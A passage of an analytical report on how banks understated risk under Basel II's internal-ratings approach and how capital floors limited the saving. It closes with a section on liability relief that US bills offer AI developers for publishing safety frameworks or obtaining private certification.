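On this basis, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they were required to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. The group with the lowest PDs accounts for €24.4 billion of this, because its PDs had the largest proportional errors, it had the most unsecured lending, and required capital rises fastest with PD for safe borrowers.

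The 76% probably overstates the bias, because sorting loans by their reported PD makes the lowest estimates look worse than they are. Suppose every company in a portfolio has a true PD of 0.5%, and the bank's estimates are spread evenly between 0.1% and 0.9%. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest quarter average 0.2%, and those companies will default at two and a half times the predicted rate. By the same logic, the highest quarter should default less often than predicted. In Germany even the highest group defaulted more often, so random error cannot be the whole explanation, though it could still account for much of the shortfall in the lowest group.

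There are two other signs of this. When Behn and colleagues compared IRB PDs with standardised-approach PDs for the same company, the understatement was only about 7% larger for fairly safe companies than for fairly risky ones, a far smaller difference than that between a multiple of almost 10 and one of 1.2. Across all IRB loans, the average PD was about a third below the actual default rate. If every PD had been too low by a third, correcting them would add about a fifth to the capital for a typical loan, rather than three-quarters.

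The recalculation also uses default rates from five years that included a severe recession, while Basel II required a long-run average. A PD that was too low for 2008 may have been about right over a longer period. The same-company comparison avoids this problem because both banks were estimating the same company's PD in the same year.

### American banks and the same loans

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examines shared national credits, the large multi-bank loans that regulators had used in their 2004 test. Since 2009 the regulators have collected risk estimates for these loans every quarter from banks adopting Basel II. The sample covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's PD for a loan with the median PD for that loan. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median, and another's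 were 69% above.

Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs). When a bank's ratio of Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its reported PD was about 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans with a median PD of 0.7%. Average PDs differed by as much as one percentage point between banks with little capital and banks with plenty. For a typical loan, that difference could change risk-weighted assets by a third.

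Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, because some banks may be less cautious than others, and so hold less capital and worry less about defaults. They found that a bank's PDs were lower relative to its peers' when its capital ratio was lower. They also allowed for how selective each bank was, because a bank might choose to lend only where it is unusually optimistic, and the link with capital remained. The link was stronger for newly made loans where the bank had organised the deal and had other reasons to take part.

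The link was stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, and much weaker for companies listed on the stock market, about which there is more public information. Similarly, Behn and colleagues found a smaller understatement for the few German companies that had an outside credit rating. Banks have less room for a favourable judgement when someone else has published a rating.

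Plosser and Santos also looked at the interest rates that banks set on loans they organised. At banks with little capital, the reported PD explained less of the rate. These banks seem to have priced loans using information that they left out of their PDs, as the German banks may have done. The version published four years later, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), has the same main results.

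The two studies conflict on where the understatement was worst. In Germany it was worst for the safest companies, which Behn and colleagues attribute to the shape of the capital formula, since a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. In the American data, weak banks' PDs were furthest below their peers' on the riskiest loans. Plosser and Santos attribute this to the same formula, since a high PD has to fall further to save the same amount. Both results may be right, because the German ones are mostly proportions and the American ones are percentage points. In percentage points, the shortfall for the safest German group was about 0.5, less than the overall average of 0.8. But if the formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence that banks were responding to it.

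Plosser and Santos did not compare banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) with actual defaults. They say their results concern bias relative to other banks, not accuracy. A bank with PDs below the median may have been right if the median bank was too cautious. The method also would not detect underestimation common to all 15 banks.

Timing also complicates the evidence. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, noted that no US bank had yet completed the trial period, when banks calculated their IRB requirements but the old rules still set their capital. Plosser and Santos's sample ends that year, so the banks in it whose capital already depended on their estimates must have been foreign. Plosser and Santos found the link with capital among both US and foreign banks. On their second measure of capital pressure, which compares a bank's capital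 ratio with the ratio expected for a bank of its type, the link was statistically clear only for the foreign banks, which fits a capital incentive. The US banks may have been preparing models that they expected to use later, but because the link appeared before their capital requirements depended on their estimates, it could also have another cause.

### Scattered PDs and consistently different LGDs

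Firestone and Rezende's own results give less reason for suspicion. They used estimates that the Federal Reserve collected in May 2011 from nine large US banks, covering 659 loans held by at least two of them. The banks often disagreed about probabilities of default (PDs). Half of the pairs of estimates differed by more than 0.17 percentage points, a large gap given the median PD of 0.36%. But most of the disagreement was unsystematic. Only three banks differed consistently from the median bank, two below it and one above, and knowing which bank had made an estimate helped little in predicting it.

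For LGDs, however, seven of the eight other banks differed consistently from the median bank. The median LGD was 41%, and the banks ranged from about 13 percentage points below the median bank to 17 points above it. Because required capital is proportional to LGD, the bank with the highest LGDs would have needed twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest for an identical set of loans.

Firestone and Rezende think that legitimate differences can explain at least part of this. Banks can learn about defaults from their many borrowers, but about losses only from the few that default. Until shortly before the study, there were no rating-agency figures for LGD to check against. Banks also differ in the discount rates they use, as they did in 2004, in how they pursue bad debts, and in whether they include very small loans, which tend to have high loss rates. The rules allowed all of these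 differences.

The correlation between banks' LGDs and PDs was −0.11, close to zero. If banks had chosen their estimates mainly to save capital, one might expect those with low LGDs to have low PDs too, although a bank might find one so much easier to lower that it left the other alone. Banks took smaller shares of loans to which they gave a higher LGD, which suggests that they believed their own estimates. Firestone and Rezende acknowledge that banks might instead have been responding to the capital charge, or working harder to lower the LGD on their largest loans.

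Plosser and Santos found no link between a US bank's capital ratio and its LGDs, even though LGDs showed larger consistent differences than the input that did vary with the need for capital. Weak evidence from Germany points the other way. Loans under the advanced version, where banks set their own LGDs, had lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the foundation version. The sample was too small to confirm the difference once Behn and colleagues allowed for differences between banks and companies. None of these studies compared banks' LGDs with what the banks eventually recovered.

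More recently, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found in *Banking on Disagreement* that banks still report different PDs to the Federal Reserve for the same borrower and loan, and that they disagree more on larger loans and in larger groups of lenders. Honest differences of opinion may therefore explain some of the apparent bias on large loans, but not why banks with less capital tend to report lower PDs.

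### Risk weights after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, covered more countries but in less detail. They used the annual accounts of 115 banks, in 21 countries, that received approval for the IRB approach between 2007 and 2010. After approval, risk-weighted assets fell from an average of 51.5% of a bank's total assets to 48.6%. That raised the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.6% to 11.2%.

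Regulators had planned a fall of this kind. It was about 6% of risk-weighted assets, slightly less than the 6.8% fall in required capital that the last impact study had projected for large banks. The size of the fall is therefore no reason to suspect the banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche had to look at which banks' risk weights fell and judge whether the cause was safer lending, better measurement, honest mistakes or manipulation.

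The fall was concentrated among banks with little capital. It was smaller in countries with stricter rules for outside auditors, and larger where many banks used the IRB approach, presumably because supervisors there were stretched. Honest modelling mistakes should not depend on how strict the oversight is. Among banks that later failed or needed rescuing, those not yet using the IRB approach reported more risk as they approached failure, as one would expect. Those already using it did not, and the ones that were also short of capital reported less.

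However, accounts for a whole bank can't show whether a particular estimate was too low, and the evidence against safer lending as the explanation is weak. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the split between company loans, home loans and liquid assets, the average effect of approval was no longer statistically significant, though the effect on weakly capitalised banks was. Few banks published that split, so the test had only 148 observations.

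They also found that bad loans rose after approval at well-capitalised banks but not at weak ones. They take this as a sign that the weak banks' models were at least as good as the others', so their low risk weights were not a mistake. But as they point out, weak banks may just have been slower to admit that loans had gone bad, in which case the result isn't evidence about their models.

### A parallel from trading

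Banks' estimates of trading losses are easier to check, but they are only a parallel because different models produce them and they cover traded securities instead of loans. A bank estimates the loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and regulators use that figure to set capital. The next day's prices show whether the actual loss was larger. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank's losses should exceed an accurate estimate 0.63 times a quarter on average.

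*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected 497 quarterly results from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, so they did not report too little risk over the period as a whole. But after a large fall in its equity (one standard deviation), a bank had 1.17 more breaches the next quarter, compared with other banks at the same time, so the financial crisis alone does not explain the increase.

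The penalty rule allows another test. Extra capital charges begin at five breaches in a year, so a bank with four has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just under it. It is hard to see why model quality would change so sharply at that point. Nobody can run a similar test on loans, but the trading results make it more believable that a bank short of capital would understate its loan risk too, since loan estimates are much harder to check.

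### Evidence that the estimates tracked risk

Barakova and Palvia (2014), in *Do banks' internal Basel risk estimates reflect risk?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Using US supervisory data, they found that risk weights under the advanced version were highly correlated with how loans later performed, while Basel I's were not. The advanced version also required more capital than Basel I, especially for recently stressed lending such as mortgages. Mortgages had shown some of the largest falls in required capital in the 2004 impact study, so banks' risk estimates evidently rose when house prices collapsed and borrowers stopped paying.

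This is good evidence that internal ratings improved on Basel I's flat charge. But it doesn't rule out bias, because a correlation measures whether a bank ranks its loans correctly, not whether its estimates are high enough. If three loans have true PDs of 1%, 2% and 4% and a bank reports 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is half what it should be. The German banks' IRB models had much the same problem. They were better than the others at identifying companies that would default, but still predicted too few defaults. Most of the estimates in the American data had also probably not yet affected any bank's capital, given when US banks went through their trial period.

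Beyhaghi and Weitzner (2023), in *Are Banks Really Informed?*, found that banks' private estimates contain information that investors lack. Changes in a bank's estimate of its expected loss on a loan to a company helped predict the company's share and bond returns in the next quarter, and whether its profits would surprise analysts. The effect came only from banks becoming more pessimistic about a company, and mainly from small and fast-growing companies.

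These banks were reporting bad news to their regulators, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that banks suppress unfavourable information once it raises their capital requirements. But a bank can record that a company is getting worse and still start from too low an estimate of its risk. A regulator can learn a lot from such estimates about which loans are deteriorating, but the estimates must also be high enough to ensure that banks hold enough capital to cover their losses.

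### What supervisors found

Supervisors had approved all the German models and were supposed to check them every year. Behn and colleagues think it would have been hard for them to notice the bias. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time, and a single portfolio has so few defaults that it is hard to tell a bad year from a lenient model. They also did not see the interest rates on the loans. Researchers, by contrast, could pool the results of 45 banks over five years.

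Some supervisors have asked banks to rate the same made-up portfolio, which removes any difference in the loans. Plosser and Santos report that the UK's Financial Services Authority did this and found that banks differed in their estimates of both the probability of default and the loss given default. Because made-up borrowers never default, such an exercise can show which banks have the lowest estimates but not whether those estimates are too low. The European Banking Authority compared large banks' risk weights in 2013 and, according to Mariathasan and Merrouche, concluded that the weights reflected both real differences in risk and other factors.

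The European Central Bank (ECB) had more power to act on what it found. In 2013 it reviewed the loans of 25 German banks, which hold most of the loans in the study by Behn and colleagues. As a result, the banks had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on loans to companies, or 0.5% of the total value of those loans. The increase tended to be larger at banks with a larger share of their loans under the IRB approach, with a correlation of 0.33. This fits the other German results, but with only 25 banks a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. Moreover, the review concerned losses that banks had been slow to recognise, which is a different failing from underestimating PDs.

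In 2017 the ECB began reviewing whether internal models that supervisors had already approved met the rules in force. The review involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff, a scale that suggests the ECB did not think the original approvals were enough.

### How much of the bias came from the capital saving?

The German data can be used to roughly separate the capital saving that regulators intended from the saving that came from low PDs. Loans under the standardised approach had an average risk weight of 61.6%. With the banks' own PDs for those loans, the IRB formula would have given 59.0%, so a bank that kept reporting PDs in the same way after moving to IRB would have saved about 4%. The actual average for IRB loans was 49.0%. Some of the gap between 59.0% and 49.0% reflects different companies and different collateral. For loans to the same company in the same year,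 after allowing for collateral, the IRB risk weight was about 6.5 percentage points lower than the PDs on the standardised loans implied, or around 11% of the 59.0% average.

On these loans, then, low PDs were worth two to three times as much to the banks as the reward for adopting the approach. The 11% is a better guide to the incentive's effect than the 76% that Behn and colleagues get from actual defaults, because it leaves out the recession and most of the random error. It may still be somewhat too high. Part of it could reflect caution on models awaiting approval, and part could reflect the winner's curse, although Basel II made that worse by letting banks hold less capital against loans they rated optimistically.

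These innocent causes probably don't account for most of it. They don't explain why banks in Germany and the United States with less capital gave the same companies lower PDs than other banks did, or why weakly capitalised banks elsewhere reported the largest falls in risk after approval. All three studies found the bias mainly at banks with the most to gain from it and the least capital to absorb the losses from a mistake.

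## How well did limits on the saving work?

Regulators worried from the start that internal ratings might save banks too much capital, so they set several limits on the saving. None of these limits corrects a low estimate. A capital floor only removes the benefit of a lower estimate once the bank's requirement has fallen to the floor, and most floors were low enough to allow errors as large as the German ones. The United States eventually set its floor so high that internal ratings could hardly save a bank any capital, which removed most of the incentive to understate risk or to adopt internal ratings in the first place.

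### Where a lower estimate stops paying

Take a bank with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the simpler rules. (Basel I and the standardised approach give different totals in practice, but assume here that they agree.) Honest internal estimates give €90 billion. By choosing favourable methods and data, the bank could report €60 billion, which would cut its required capital from €7.2 billion to €4.8 billion if nothing stood in the way. With a floor, the calculation becomes:

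```
required capital = 8% × the higher of (internal figure) and (floor × simpler figure)
```

If the floor is 72.5%, each cut in the bank's internal figure brings the full capital saving until the figure reaches €72.5 billion, where required capital is €5.8 billion. A further cut to €60 billion saves nothing. The bank therefore keeps €1.4 billion of the €2.4 billion it hoped to save, and it can understate its risk by almost a fifth before the floor has any effect.

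The result depends heavily on where the floor stands. The table shows the risk-weighted assets that would set the bank's requirement, in billions of euros:

| Floor | Bank reports 90 | Bank reports 60 | Gain from the low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 72.5% | 90 | 72.5 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 85% | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

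For this bank, a 95% floor amounts to a flat 5% discount for adopting the IRB approach, with no reward for a low estimate. But the floor doesn't depend on a bank's true risk, so a bank with weaker borrowers and an honest figure of €110 billion could still gain €15 billion by understating that figure.

### Basel II's temporary floors

The first floors were supposed to last only while banks changed over. According to *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Risk-Based Capital Standards* (Thompson, 2006), a memo to the FDIC's board, regulators in 2001 envisioned that the foundation version would require two or three percent less capital than the standardised approach. With the further saving from the advanced version limited to 10%, the total saving was capped at 12% or 13% for two years.

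The Basel Committee then loosened the limit. Its 2003 proposal let a bank's required capital fall by 10% in the first year and 20% in the second. The 2004 agreement kept those figures for banks using the advanced version, as floors of 90% and then 80% of the Basel I requirement, and gave banks using the foundation version an extra year at 95%. The floors were due to lapse after 2009, but the Committee kept the 80% floor when the financial crisis came.

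EU law included these floors, and they were in force for most of the years in which German banks understated their probabilities of default (PDs). The floors evidently did not prevent the bias, because a floor applies to the whole bank, while the German banks moved their loans to the IRB approach in stages. If half of a bank's requirement came from IRB loans, the requirement on those loans could fall by 40% before the total reached an 80% floor. Among the 115 banks that Mariathasan and Merrouche studied, risk-weighted assets fell by about 6% on average after approval. The floors may have constrained a few extreme cases, but a typical bank stayed well above them.

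### A limit on the total

US regulators wanted tighter limits. The 2004 impact study projected a fall in capital that FDIC staff considered unacceptable for the safety of the banks. The 2006 proposal set floors of 95%, 90% and 85% in three successive years, kept the leverage ratio, and added a trigger under which regulators would revise the rules if total required capital fell by more than 10%.

The 10% trigger was the vaguest of these limits. Thompson's memo lists it among the agencies' objectives, which described the regulation but were not part of it. In February 2007, GAO reported that regulators had still not decided how to calculate the fall in required capital or what to do if it exceeded 10%.

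Even a precise trigger would have done little to deter an individual bank from understating its risk. Suppose ten banks like the one in the example all report honestly, so that their total falls from €1,000 billion to €900 billion, exactly at the limit. One of them then reports €60 billion instead of €90 billion, and the total drops to €870 billion. Regulators then raise every bank's figure by 3.4% to bring the total back to €900 billion. That bank's figure rises to about €62 billion, so it keeps €28 billion of its €30 billion gain. The nine honest banks bear most of the increase, as their figures rise to about €93 billion each.

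An honest bank that expects others to understate their risk therefore has more reason to do the same. Only about 11 banks were required to join, so they might have restrained one another, but they would have reported much of the detail to regulators in confidence. A floor on each bank avoids this problem because it limits the same bank that lowers its estimate. The trigger worked more like the Committee's scaling factor, which changes the general level of capital but leaves the reward for a low estimate almost unchanged.

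In the final rule of December 2007, regulators dropped the 10% trigger but kept the three floors (95%, 90% and 85%) and the leverage ratio. They also promised to study the new system after the second year. If the study found serious deficiencies, banks would generally have to stay at the 85% floor until regulators had fixed them. No US bank had finished its practice period when Congress changed the law in 2010, so the floors never set any bank's requirement.

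### The leverage ratio as a floor

Blum argued for a leverage ratio because it leaves a dishonest bank with something to lose. More simply, the ratio also sets a minimum level of capital based on the bank's size. Basel III, the agreements that followed the crisis, requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures (roughly its assets plus some commitments) and at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets. The two requirements are equal when risk-weighted assets are half of total exposures.

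If the bank in the example has exposures of €150 billion, a lower estimate stops saving Tier 1 capital at €75 billion, close to where a 72.5% floor would stop it. With exposures of €200 billion, the saving stops at €100 billion, so the bank gains nothing by understating. With exposures of €110 billion, it stops only at €55 billion, so the bank can report €60 billion without reaching the limit. The leverage ratio therefore strongly restrains banks full of mortgages and government bonds, but only weakly restrains those that lend mostly to companies.

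The older US ratio was stricter. To count as well capitalised, an insured American bank needed Tier 1 capital of at least 5% of its assets and 6% of its risk-weighted assets, so reducing its average risk weight below about 83% saved no further Tier 1 capital. In the 2004 impact study, the average weight on ordinary home mortgages was under 22%. The rule would have removed most of the saving for a lender like Washington Mutual, which helps to explain why that bank and three larger ones campaigned against it.

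### The permanent US floor

The Collins Amendment, a section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, made the general capital rules a permanent floor for the largest banks (the 100% row in the table). OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes how these banks calculate their requirement under two frameworks and have to meet the more stringent one.

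Banks no longer saved capital by adopting the advanced approach. A bank could still save capital by lowering its estimates, but only if its internal figure was above the general one, and only until the two figures were equal. The internal figure can be higher because the advanced approach includes a charge for operational risk and the general rules do not.

The change also complicates the American evidence of bias. Plosser and Santos's data begin in 2010, and for most of the period covered, US banks knew that low PDs would seldom save them capital. This makes it less likely that the US banks with little capital reported low PDs to prepare for a future saving.

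In *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026) write that the advanced approaches added complexity and burden "without commensurate benefits", and that a standardised method would give more consistent requirements. But Congress had taken away the capital saving that had attracted banks to the advanced approaches.

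### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a permanent international limit, the output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised methods would give. The Committee had noted a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' risk weights, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), the policy statement containing the final UK rules.

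The German data allow a rough test of such a floor. The intended saving of about 4% and the further 11% from low PDs would together have cut a bank's requirement on these loans to about 85% of the standardised one, still well above the floor. A bank with the average bias would therefore have kept all of its gain and could have added more. Regulators have since changed the standardised weights, and some banks' requirements were surely lower than the average, but the output floor seems to limit only the gains from extremely low estimates.

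Minimum values for individual estimates limit the capital saving on a particular loan, even when the bank is far above its overall floor. In the UK rules, the minimum loss given default (LGD) for the unsecured part of a partly secured retail loan is 30%. An earlier draft mistakenly set it at 25%. Because capital is proportional to LGD, the mistake would have cut the requirement at the minimum by a sixth.

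The floor is also weaker while regulators phase it in. The EU started at 50% in 2025 and moved to 55% in 2026. At 55%, the bank in the example can report €60 billion and keep its entire gain.

### What the limits cost

Banks mainly object that floors penalise safe assets, and the arithmetic supports them. Under the IRB formula, a €100 million loan to an unrated company needs €2.4 million of capital if its probability of default is 0.10% and €7.4 million if it is 1%. While the bank is at a 72.5% floor, either loan adds €5.8 million, because both have a standardised weight of 100%. The safer loan therefore needs more than twice the capital it would under the formula, while the riskier one needs less.

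This repeats Basel I's flat charge, which led banks to move their safest loans off their books. They would probably respond to the same incentive now, but recent evidence on the size of the effect is thin. A statement in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) says that excessive requirements on low-risk activities have constrained credit and pushed business to less regulated lenders. Aiken and colleagues say more cautiously that some requirements "may have accelerated" the movement of activities such as mortgage lending and servicing out of banks. Their example includes rules on mortgage servicing that have nothing to do with internal models. There is slightly more evidence on the leverage ratio. US regulators revised the version for the largest banks in November 2025, partly to address what the staff call unintended incentive effects. The regulators presumably believe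 these effects are real, but the revision doesn't show how large they are.

Another objection is that a bank with less to gain will spend less on measuring risk. GAO's interviews are evidence against this, at least for the early years. Between April 2006 and January 2007, its staff spoke to officials at every bank that would have to adopt the US rules. The banks already knew about the proposed floors. Most said they had been improving their risk systems for years and were fitting Basel II into that work. Most also reported significant costs, and overall they considered the new rules an improvement on Basel I. According to Thompson's memo, the preparations also led to more spending on risk measurement and more independence for the staff who assign ratings, before any bank had saved capital.

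The banks had no choice, however, so the interviews don't show what they would have spent voluntarily. The interviews do suggest that a regulator can get better risk systems by requiring them. It is harder to say whether banks maintained the systems well after 2010, when the systems could rarely save capital. Staff complained about the burden, which suggests that the banks ran at least part of the systems for the regulators' benefit.

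The complaint that the rules treated banks unequally across countries is correct. In the first year under the 2006 proposal, the US floor would have held the example bank at €95 billion, while the international floor for the advanced version would have let it go down to €90 billion. The difference is €400 million of capital, or about €32 million a year at the funding costs assumed earlier. In later years, an honest bank with a figure of €90 billion would have faced no difference. The handicap was larger for mortgage lenders, whose honestly calculated figures were much lower. Still, the difference was small for the example bank, which had a capital requirement of €7.2 billion, and nobody at the 2006 Senate hearing produced evidence that stricter rules had hurt American banks.

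Differences between countries' rules have weakened the limits themselves more visibly, because each country hesitates to go first. The Prudential Regulation Authority delayed its rules by a year, to 2027, citing uncertainty about when other countries would adopt theirs, as well as competitiveness and growth. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reports that the floor would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average increase of 8%. At the 8% minimum, banks would need about €40 billion more capital, which gives them a strong reason to keep lobbying against the floor.

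### Internal models at the end of 2026

US regulators have proposed ending the use of internal models for credit risk capital requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), a fact sheet on proposals that the three banking agencies issued on 19 March, states that the advanced approaches would be eliminated and that the largest banks would use a single set of calculations with standardised credit risk weights. Banks could still use models for market risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Until new rules take effect, the largest banks must calculate their requirement under both the advanced and standardised approaches.

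Dropping the models would change total capital requirements only slightly. Aiken and colleagues estimate that this proposal would raise the largest banks' requirements for common equity by 1.4%, with higher charges on trading outweighing lower charges on traditional lending. Banks would still have some room to judge in their own favour. The risk weight on a corporate loan would depend partly on the company's "assessed creditworthiness", and the bank would probably do much of that assessment because the Dodd-Frank Act also removed outside credit ratings from the capital rules.

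The UK is keeping internal models but narrowing their use. Under the rules that take effect on 1 January 2027, banks can still apply to the Prudential Regulation Authority for permission to use these models for credit risk. Banks that now use their own estimates for property loans repaid from rent will have to switch to the standardised approach, or apply to sort the loans into categories set by the regulator. The output floor starts the same day and rises to its full level by 2030. Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?*, a software vendor's guide, gives that level as 72.5%, the same as the international level.

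EU banks also continue to use the IRB approach, and the debate there is over how far the floor should rise. In June, European regulators rejected banks' calls for major changes to the capital rules (PYMNTS, *Banking Sector Unhappy With EU Updates to Capital Regulations*, 2026). By October, the French supervisor was asking for permanent changes to the floor, which its Finnish and Dutch counterparts resisted (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, 2026). One option is to make the temporary relief permanent, which Walker (2026) found would give banks the biggest cut by 2033 (*Rewriting the output floor*). The European Banking Authority aims to advise on future revisions before the end of the year, and the EU plans a banking reform by early 2027.

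## What regulatory relief have AI developers been offered for adopting safety frameworks?

American legislators have proposed protection from lawsuits for AI developers that publish safety documents or have a private body certify their models. The best-known bills have stalled or lost the protection before they passed. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and give them nothing in return. In the European Union, developers that sign an official code of practice get somewhat easier treatment from the regulator.

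### What a safety framework contains

A developer's safety framework is its policy on testing and safeguards. It relies mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A developer might set one at the point where a model could give someone with ordinary scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. It then tests whether each new model reaches that threshold. If the model is below it, the developer can release the model with the usual safeguards. If the model reaches it, the developer may have to add filters that block dangerous answers, better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, or delay the release until both are ready.

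The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require a fuller framework. The framework would have to explain how the developer identifies its thresholds, assesses models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it inside the company. It would also have to cover outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the response to serious incidents.

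A developer therefore gains from finding that its model is below a threshold, even if no legislature offers it anything, because it avoids delay and the cost of safeguards. Basel II similarly rewarded banks for low estimates, but each reduction in a borrower's estimated probability of default saved a bank some capital, while a developer saves as much with a model just below a threshold as with one far below it. Developers also usually choose their own thresholds and safeguards, whereas regulators wrote the formula that converted banks' estimates into capital requirements. The bills would also reward developers for adopting a framework or something similar.

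### Relief for publishing documents

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would give the broadest protection. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that its model caused or materially enabled. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

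To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework, and follow it before releasing the model. It must also publish a summary of its test results at release. The protection covers negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), which is the usual ground for suing over an accident, but not harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

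The developer would not need an official to approve its protocol. It has to describe its thresholds, but the bill sets no minimum for how strict they are, and it requires only an "illustrative summary" of what the developer may do when a model reaches one. The developer can also redact trade secrets. After a disaster, a court would presumably decide whether the developer had met the conditions. A developer that had broken its protocol would lose the protection, but the bill requires it to follow the protocol only before release, so it might keep the protection if it later failed to monitor the model.

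OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson praised it for focusing on serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). Another OpenAI representative testified against a patchwork of state requirements and called for a federal framework. After several extended committee deadlines, the Illinois Senate sent the bill back on 22 May to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

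The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would offer narrower protection and require more disclosure. It would make a developer immune from civil suits over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the training data, evaluations, limitations and protections against errors, and the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including those hidden from users. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures.

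The immunity would again exclude recklessness and wilful misconduct. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a material new failure, and would lose the immunity for any later harm that a missed update caused. No regulator would check the documents. A model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, so the standard would depend on what other developers publish.

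The developer does not have to set thresholds or promise safeguards in these documents, so they are not a safety framework. But as in SB 3444, the developer gets immunity in exchange for disclosure, with no test of how safe the product is. The RISE Act was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress did not pass it in time. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images. The RISE Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January.

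### Relief for private certification

A policy that a developer publishes may be weak. SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have relied on outside certification instead. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's first version, which would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" had certified. The state's attorney general would have chosen these organisations after reviewing their plans for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape control. Certification would have been voluntary, and the organisation could have withdrawn it from a model that no longer met its standards.

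The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May 2025 the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. This was probably a much smaller benefit. A person suing for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so the presumption would matter mainly if courts required unusually strong evidence to overcome it. It would also give little protection against product defect claims, because a maker can be liable for a defect however careful it was.

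The bill then stayed in committee until January 2026, when a new version dropped the presumption. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the final law requires a state agency to begin by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The summary mentions no legal protection for developers who use these organizations. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the state Senate passed the new version 31 to 7 in January and accepted the Assembly's amendments in August without a vote against, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September. The Judiciary Committee had backed the bill 10 to 0 in April 2025, subject to amendments, and the amended text contained the presumption. The votes therefore do not show that the legal protection had held the bill back.

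The idea had already spread to other states. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, a group that backed SB 813, expected similar bills elsewhere. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced in the 2025–26 session, would create a presumption against liability if a licensed verifier had approved the model for the kind of risk that caused the injury. To overcome it, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally apply. The Ohio presumption is therefore stronger than California's was, and it applies to liability in general, including claims that don't depend on carelessness.

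The Ohio bill would also put more pressure on the verifier. Each verifier would propose its own definition of acceptable risk in a plan, which the attorney general would have to find adequate before granting a licence. The verifier would have to withdraw its approval from a developer that broke its own policies, refused monitoring or failed to make required corrections. If a verified model then caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent, the attorney general would revoke the verifier's licence, though it might first get a chance to fix the problem.

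### Relief through an official body

None of these bills would grant a developer relief because an official had approved its framework. SB 3444 comes closest, by giving developers that already have a similar protocol two other ways to qualify. One is to sign an agreement that gives a federal agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation. The agency can publish information about the models after their release, and the developer must certify the agreement to the state's attorney general. But the protection depends on having the agreement, so a developer would still qualify if its model did badly in the agency's tests.

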